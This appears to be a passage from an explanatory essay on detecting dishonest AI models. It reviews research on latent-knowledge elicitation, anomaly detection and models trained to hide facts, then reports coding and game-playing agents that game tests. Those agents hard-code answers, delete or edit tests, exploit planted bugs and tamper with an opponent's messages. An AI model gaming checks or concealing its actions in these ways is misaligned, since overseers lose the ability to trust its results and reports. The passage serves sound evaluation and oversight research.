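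*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) explains why asking a model questions and rewarding correct answers may fail even if every reward is right. Suppose an engineer labels 1,000 simple programs as correct or faulty and makes no mistakes. One model learns to report whether a program is correct, and another learns to report what the engineer would think. Both get all 1,000 right. They differ only on programs with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice, which is where the engineer most needs help.

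Friedl and colleagues distinguish honesty from truth. An answer y to a question about Y is *truthful* if Y really equals y. It is *honest* if y is the most likely value according to the agent's own beliefs:

Pr(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ Pr(Y = z | what the agent observes), for every possible value z.

A weather model that thinks sunshine is 70 percent likely and answers "sunny" is honest even if the day was cloudy. An *evaluation simulator* instead gives the answer that its evaluator would believe. The paper proves two results about agents that perform as well as possible:

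- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, every such agent is an evaluation simulator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training that has no preference among equally capable agents *may* produce an evaluation simulator.

The second result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a guarantee but doesn't show how often training goes wrong. Real training methods may also favor one kind of agent over the other for reasons unrelated to the score. Still, it means a developer can't establish honesty just by collecting more correct labels on easy cases.

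One alternative is to look for a change in how the model reaches its answer. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* suggests finding out why readings normally look good in examples without tampering, then testing whether the same reason applies to a new example. For instance, if a camera normally shows a diamond because a diamond is there, a picture with another cause should stand out.

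Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried a simpler statistical version. They trained two small models to answer correctly when certain names appeared in a question and to use a faulty rule when others did. They then trained detectors on the models' normal internal activity on easy questions and tested whether the detectors could recognize the faulty rule on hard ones. The best detector averaged 0.94 on one model and 0.79 on the other, and no detector worked across all models and tasks.

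In earlier versions of this test, one name always marked the correct answers and another the faulty ones. When Johnston and colleagues used many names instead, detection generally became harder, sometimes much harder. Some of the earlier success had apparently come from recognizing a name, which would not help detect real tampering.

Another approach is to get the agent to reveal the information itself. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies that fit a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective techniques involved writing the start of the model's answer and letting it continue, which often led it to reveal the secret. These models had learned to hide one specific fact, whereas an agent that has altered its record might hide something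 that nobody thinks to ask about.

### Practical checks on coding agents

Developers who can't tell what a model knows can still collect evidence about its work. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of doing this on 154 hard programming problems. Three coding agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google attempted each problem. They could read and change the visible tests, but up to 30 percent of the tests were hidden from them. A person reviewed the suspicious cases.

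| Check | What it examines | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | Whether the code passes tests the agent never saw | 14 submissions passed only the visible tests: 7 cheats, 3 partial shortcuts and 4 honest failures |
| File-edit detection | Whether the agent changed or deleted the tests | One edit that removed a time limit, and five deletions after the code had already passed |
| Model judge (GPT-5) | The problem and the final code | 3 false alarms and 2 misses in 308 submissions, of which 12 were cheats |

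Held-out tests take little effort to run, and an agent can't raise its score on them through persuasion. But they have the same gaps as the visible tests. In three cases, Anthropic's agent wrote a shortcut that did not solve the general problem but still passed every test, because the tests covered too few kinds of input. In other attempts, the agent stored a few answers in its code and failed even the visible tests, so a developer who examined only successful submissions would not have noticed.

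The file check correctly recorded that files had changed, but five of its six alarms had no effect on the score. Google's agent had apparently learned to clean up after itself. The sixth flagged submission was correct even under the original tests.

The judge did best, but the evidence is weak. Only four or five of the 12 cheats involved problems with a clear right answer. The judge, GPT-5, caught them all, but a judge that missed 30 percent of such cases would still catch four out of four about a quarter of the time. Gabor and colleagues also reviewed mainly the submissions that some check had flagged, so a cheat that passed every check would not count as a miss. They cite other research in which judges did much worse on larger software projects.

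Nine of the problems had faulty tests. For one of them, any pair of numbers with a certain property was a correct answer, but the test accepted only (20250126, 1). OpenAI's agent stored answers in its code in 4 of 9 attempts on these problems, compared with 0.7 percent of attempts on the others. A developer who finds cheating concentrated in certain tasks should therefore check those tasks for faults before blaming the agent.

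This judge saw only the finished code. Reading the *transcript*, the log of what the agent did and wrote along the way, can also expose a search for stored answers or an edit that the agent later reversed. If separate software records each command, the list of commands is evidence the agent does not control, unlike the agent's own explanation of why it ran them.

A developer can also remove a suspected way to cheat and see whether scores fall. NIST describes how the company Scale AI caught models looking up answers online. Blocking a website that hosted many of the tests lowered the models' performance by about 15 percent. The drop indicates roughly how much the scores depended on the site, though some of the help the models got from it may have been legitimate.

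### Planted opportunities to cheat

When cheating arises naturally, nobody knows the true number of cases. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* avoids this problem by planting opportunities to cheat in 21 text games and having the software record each time an agent takes one. An agent can find a file with the solution, exploit a bug in the game's code, read its opponent's instructions or write messages into what the opponent sees.

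Twelve models took a planted opportunity to cheat in 17.2 percent of three-game sessions on average, with rates ranging from 8.5 percent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast. A model's behavior with one opportunity did little to predict its behavior with the others. GPT-5.4 never opened the solution file but exploited the bugs in 28 percent of sessions, while GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60 percent and tampered with the opponent's messages in only 6 percent. A single planted file would therefore be a poor test of an agent's general honesty.

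The count is exact, but some of the counted actions may not have been attempts to cheat. An agent may open a file out of curiosity, and a weak player may trigger one of the planted bugs by mistakenly moving a large disk onto a smaller one in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The instructions for these games did not forbid reading other files. The researchers think most of the cheating was deliberate because some models wrote that they were breaking the rules and, in a separate experiment, models that had cheated once almost always did so again.

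The agent's intent may not matter to someone judging a result. NIST treats a solution as cheating if it violates what the evaluator intended, regardless of what the model understood. If an agent opened the solution file by accident, its score is still weak evidence of its skill at the game.

Planted opportunities also help test the other checks. If the software has recorded 40 cheats and a transcript reader finds 30 of them, the reader misses about a quarter of cheats of that kind. *EvilGenie* could not provide such a figure because its count of cheats came partly from the checks it was testing.

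### Goals without outside evidence

Sometimes the evidence does not exist when the record is made. When a firm estimates its bad debts in December, nobody knows which customers will pay. But auditors usually finish some weeks later and can check the estimate against what has happened since. If two customers who owed $9,000 have gone bankrupt by February, the manager's estimate of $2,000 is hard to defend. The designer of an AI agent can also wait for evidence, rewarding a forecast only after the event, or a software repair only after it has run for a month without failing.

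Waiting doesn't help with a brand that the company never sells. An auditor can estimate its value separately, or compare the manager's earlier forecasts of the brand's sales with actual sales. But if two honest experts value the brand at $40 million and $60 million, the auditor can't use either figure to show that a manager who reports $55 million believes the brand is worth $45 million.

AI agents also get tasks of this sort, such as explaining an idea well or planning how to control a system that nobody has built. The record is then somebody's opinion, which an agent can improve by being persuasive. A developer can plant errors to measure how often reviewers miss them, but this only tests for errors that someone knew how to plant. The developer has the same problem as the engineer with the 1,000 simple programs, because good judgment on cases with known answers doesn't guarantee good judgment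 on the rest.

Rewarding only the parts of a plan that someone can verify, such as its citations, would draw effort away from its reasoning, as in the multitask model. It may be better to give no extra reward for the score and to treat the plan as unverified advice, which someone can use where a mistake would be easy to reverse.
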